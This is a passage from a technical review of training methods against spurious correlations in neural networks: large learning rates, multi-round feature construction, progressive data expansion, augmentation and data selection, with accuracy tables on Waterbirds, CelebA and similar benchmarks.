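### Large learning rates

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, makes networks rely less on spurious features. In most of the experiments, the networks trained at a constant rate until they had fitted every training example, so the differences don't come from stopping some networks before they had fitted the data.

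The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tried. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The first four rows use test data without the spurious correlation, and the last gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Bright digit beside a dim one (core) | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
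| Digit joined to a photograph (core) | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Digit joined to a photograph (core) | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| CelebA | Swin transformer, pretrained | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Under the proposed explanation, the network learns the spurious feature early in training and gets the minority examples wrong. Large steps make the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these errors. The loss on a confident error grows roughly in proportion to the size of the output, while the loss on a correct answer shrinks exponentially.

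For example, suppose 2.5% of the examples in a batch are minority examples with margins of −1, and the rest have margins of +1. The minority examples then contribute about 10% of the total loss. If all the outputs become five times as large, the minority share rises to about 95%. This in effect reweights the data toward minority examples without group labels, and the large updates that follow disrupt the part of the network that relies on the spurious feature.

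In the experiments, accuracy on data without the spurious correlation closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a higher learning rate could cause both. The mechanism is also hard to reconcile with spectral decoupling, which prevents outputs from growing, so using both might weaken the effect of the large learning rate.

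The paper doesn't report scores after last-layer retraining, so a better last layer could explain at least part of the gain. It does examine the representation in other ways, including class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the rest. For ResNet-18 on colored digits, selectivity ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across the learning rates. The activations clearly changed, but selectivity doesn't measure how well a linear classifier can read out the core feature, since the classifier can often cancel the spurious part of neurons that respond to both core and spurious features.

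In a separate set of runs on colored digits, tuning other settings did nearly as well as tuning the learning rate. Tuning the learning rate gave at most 92.2%, and tuning batch size, momentum, either of two weight penalties, or either of two alternative training methods gave between 89.7% and 91.8%. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from starting with an unusually poor ERM network, which would also make a new method look very good by comparison.

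### Building features over several rounds

Another approach is to make the network look for a second feature after it has found the first. *Rich Feature Construction* belongs to this family. A simple version of the idea works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Increase the weight of the examples it gets wrong until the features it used no longer predict the label.
3. Train another network on the reweighted data, which now favors a different feature.
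4. Repeat for several rounds.
5. Train a final network to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones, with a separate last layer for each. Its shared representation then has to support every set of answers.

On Waterbirds, a first network that used only the background would get 240 training images wrong. Counting each one about 19 times would give them as much weight as all the other images together, and the background would no longer help predict the label. JTT uses errors in a similar way but keeps only the second network, whereas here the final representation has to keep the features each network learned.

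FeAT (Yongqiang Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea within a single network. It trains on examples the network handles poorly while continuing to train on those it handles well, so that new features don't replace old ones.

These methods share some weaknesses with earlier ones. On Waterbirds, the second round still has only 240 exceptions to learn from. If the labels are noisy, many of the first network's errors would be mislabelled images. At 100% correlation, that network might make no errors, and this simple version would have nothing to reweight.

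Izmailov and colleagues proposed Rich Feature Construction as a candidate for the fair test but didn't test it. The test would need an extra control, because a method that trains several networks has an advantage over one ERM network even if its rounds don't find different features. The control should be a final network trained in the same way to reproduce several ERM networks that differ only in their random seeds.

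### Starting with balanced data

Training could also prevent the network from learning the spurious feature faster than the core features. The PDE method, introduced in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), starts training on a small set with groups of equal size and gradually adds the rest of the data.

Their theory explains why the start of training could matter so much. They study a small convolutional network whose filters apply a cubic function, on inputs with one core patch, one spurious patch and noise. Let x be how strongly a filter responds to one of the features. Each training step changes it to roughly

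x + ηAx²,

where η is the learning rate and A depends on the feature's strength and its correlation with the label. Growth speeds up as x increases, so a small difference in A becomes enormous. If A is 10% larger for the spurious feature and both responses start equal, the core response has grown only about 11-fold when the spurious one runs away. Both begin very close to zero, so the core response is still tiny.

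The spurious feature wins this race if

β_s³ (2λ − 1) > β_c³,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features. At 95% correlation, the spurious feature needs to be only about 4% stronger. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for very wide networks has no cubes, and it requires an advantage of 11%.

Deng and colleagues prove that, at the end of this early stage, the filters have learned the spurious feature and their response to the core feature has barely changed. Their theorem concerns the features themselves, unlike the one on gradient starvation, and describes a failure to learn the core feature rather than suppression of it. It doesn't cover later training.

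In a balanced set, λ = 0.5 and the condition can't hold. Majority and minority examples push the filters in opposite directions along the spurious feature, and the pushes cancel. PDE uses this in two stages:

1. Reduce every group to the size of the smallest and train on the result for a fixed number of epochs. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images.
2. Add a small random batch of the remaining images every few epochs, drawn as evenly from the groups as possible, and continue training. Once the small groups run out, all the new images come from the large ones.

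At the end, PDE keeps the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The method needs group labels for the training set.

Deng and colleagues argue that momentum carries the benefit of the first stage into the second. Momentum adds a running average of past gradients to each update, so the core feature should keep growing when training switches to unbalanced data. But with a typical momentum coefficient of 0.9, a gradient's contribution falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 steps, so any lasting benefit probably comes from features the network has already learned.

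PDE's reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 90.0%, compared with 72.7% for ERM, and its average gain over the best earlier method across benchmarks is 2.8 points. Training was also up to ten times faster. These scores use each network's original last layer, so they don't isolate the quality of the features. ERM networks reached 91.1% and 92.9% on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining, so a better last layer could explain PDE's entire gain over ERM there, even if its features are no better.

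Deng and colleagues also show heat maps that highlight the background for ERM and the bird for PDE. Such maps depend on the last-layer weights as well as the representation, so the same doubt remains.

### Augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues compared five data augmentation policies fairly by training ERM networks with each and retraining every last layer. The policies were no augmentation, the usual random crops and horizontal flips, MixUp combined with crops and flips, Random Erasing, and AugMix. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, and AugMix blends several randomly distorted copies of the same image.

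AugMix gave the best score on all four image datasets. The improvements were small, though, and networks trained without augmentation did about as well on every dataset except the chest X-rays.

A poorly chosen augmentation policy lowered scores more than a well-chosen one raised them. MixUp helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but cut the score on satellite images from 42% to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending such detailed images makes the task too hard. Random Erasing lowered the score on Waterbirds, where it may hide the small birds. No policy is safe by default, because how much each one alters core and spurious features depends on the images.

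### Choosing which examples to keep

Removing training examples can change the correlation itself, but standard ways of choosing which to remove tend to measure the wrong thing. A common score, EL2N, measures the network's error on an image early in training. On data with a strong shortcut, that error mostly depends on whether the background matches the label. When Fazla and Hashemi kept the 10% of Waterbirds images with the lowest EL2N scores, worst-group accuracy was 39.9%. Keeping the highest-scoring 10% gave 88.1%, but the same selection gave only 52.7% on colored digits with 99.5% correlation.

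Their 2026 method scores the two features separately, without group labels:

1. Train a deliberately biased network. After each epoch, give more weight to the examples it already gets right, which are mostly those where the shortcut works.
2. Freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs.
3. Give each image two scores, its average loss over training in each network. The first measures how hard the spurious feature is and the second how hard the core feature is.
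4. Keep the images with a high spurious score, and fill the remaining places from the rest according to their core scores.
5. Train an ordinary ERM network on the selected images.

In step 2, suppose the biased network assigns 95% probability to "waterbird" whenever it detects water and 95% to "landbird" whenever it detects land. For a waterbird on water, this gives the correct class a log-odds advantage of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the second network has little left to learn from that image. For a waterbird on land, the correct class has a disadvantage of 2.94, and the second network has to use the bird to overcome it.

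The table compares worst-group accuracies. MetaShift contains photographs in varying contexts, and UrbanCars-B has cars whose backgrounds and nearby objects are both shortcuts.

| Dataset | ERM, all data | ERM, all data, last layer retrained | ERM on the selected 10% | ERM on a random 10%, balanced using group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Colored digits | 56.6% | 74.2% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
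| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 77.5% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

(The table implies a gain of 10.8 points on Waterbirds, slightly below the 11.33 that Fazla and Hashemi give elsewhere in the paper.)

This comparison isn't quite the fair test, because they didn't retrain the last layer of their own network. On Waterbirds, a better last layer could again explain the gain. But on the other three datasets, the new network with its original last layer beat ERM with a retrained one by 4 to 9 points. If the retrained scores measured ERM's features accurately, the selected data must have produced better features.

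However, retrained scores can understate ERM's features, particularly when the held-out set is small. Fazla and Hashemi also took the retrained scores for Waterbirds and colored digits from other work, where training settings may have differed. They ran the MetaShift and UrbanCars-B comparisons themselves, so the 6.8-point lead on UrbanCars-B is the strongest sign of better features. The 4.2-point lead on MetaShift is less than twice the standard deviation of their method's score.

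Group balance alone seems to account for much of the benefit. A random subset with equal groups did just as well on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B. It did worse on colored digits and MetaShift, which suggests that scoring the core feature helps there. However, the random subset's result on colored digits varied by almost 14 points between runs.

Fazla and Hashemi cite 2025 work by Mulchandani and Kim for the related idea that even a few training examples with an easy spurious feature and a hard core feature can make a network rely mainly on the spurious one. If so, removing those examples might be enough to prevent this, while leaving most of the training data in place.

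### Compared with changing the pretrained model

The table sets some changes in training against changes of pretrained model. All the scores are from Izmailov and colleagues, after last-layer retraining.

| Change | Dataset | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM to group DRO | CelebA | 89.4% | 91.1% | +1.7 |
| No augmentation to MixUp | Satellite images | 42% | 30% | −12 |
| ResNet-50 to ConvNext Large | Waterbirds | 92.9% | 97.2% | +4.3 |
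| ResNet-50 to the best ConvNext tried | CelebA | 89.4% | 92.2% | +2.8 |
| ResNet-50 to ConvNext Small | Satellite images | 41.6% | 50.6% | +9.0 |
| BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Base | MultiNLI | 73.8% | 82.3% | +8.5 |

Group DRO's largest gain on these benchmarks is 1.7 points, while a better pretrained model adds about 3 to 9 points. Freeze then Train's average gain in the noisy Dominoes tests is within that range, at 4.1 points. If the gains from selecting data persist in the fair test, they would be about as large as those from a better pretrained model.

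The comparison isn't entirely even, since replacing the pretrained model usually also changes the architecture and the pretraining data. It also provides little evidence about tasks for which no suitable pretrained model exists. On those tasks, the network has to learn the core feature from the biased data, and a training method can help more. Spectral decoupling's one success in the fair test came in that setting, and a pretrained ResNet-18 might have gained less from the method.
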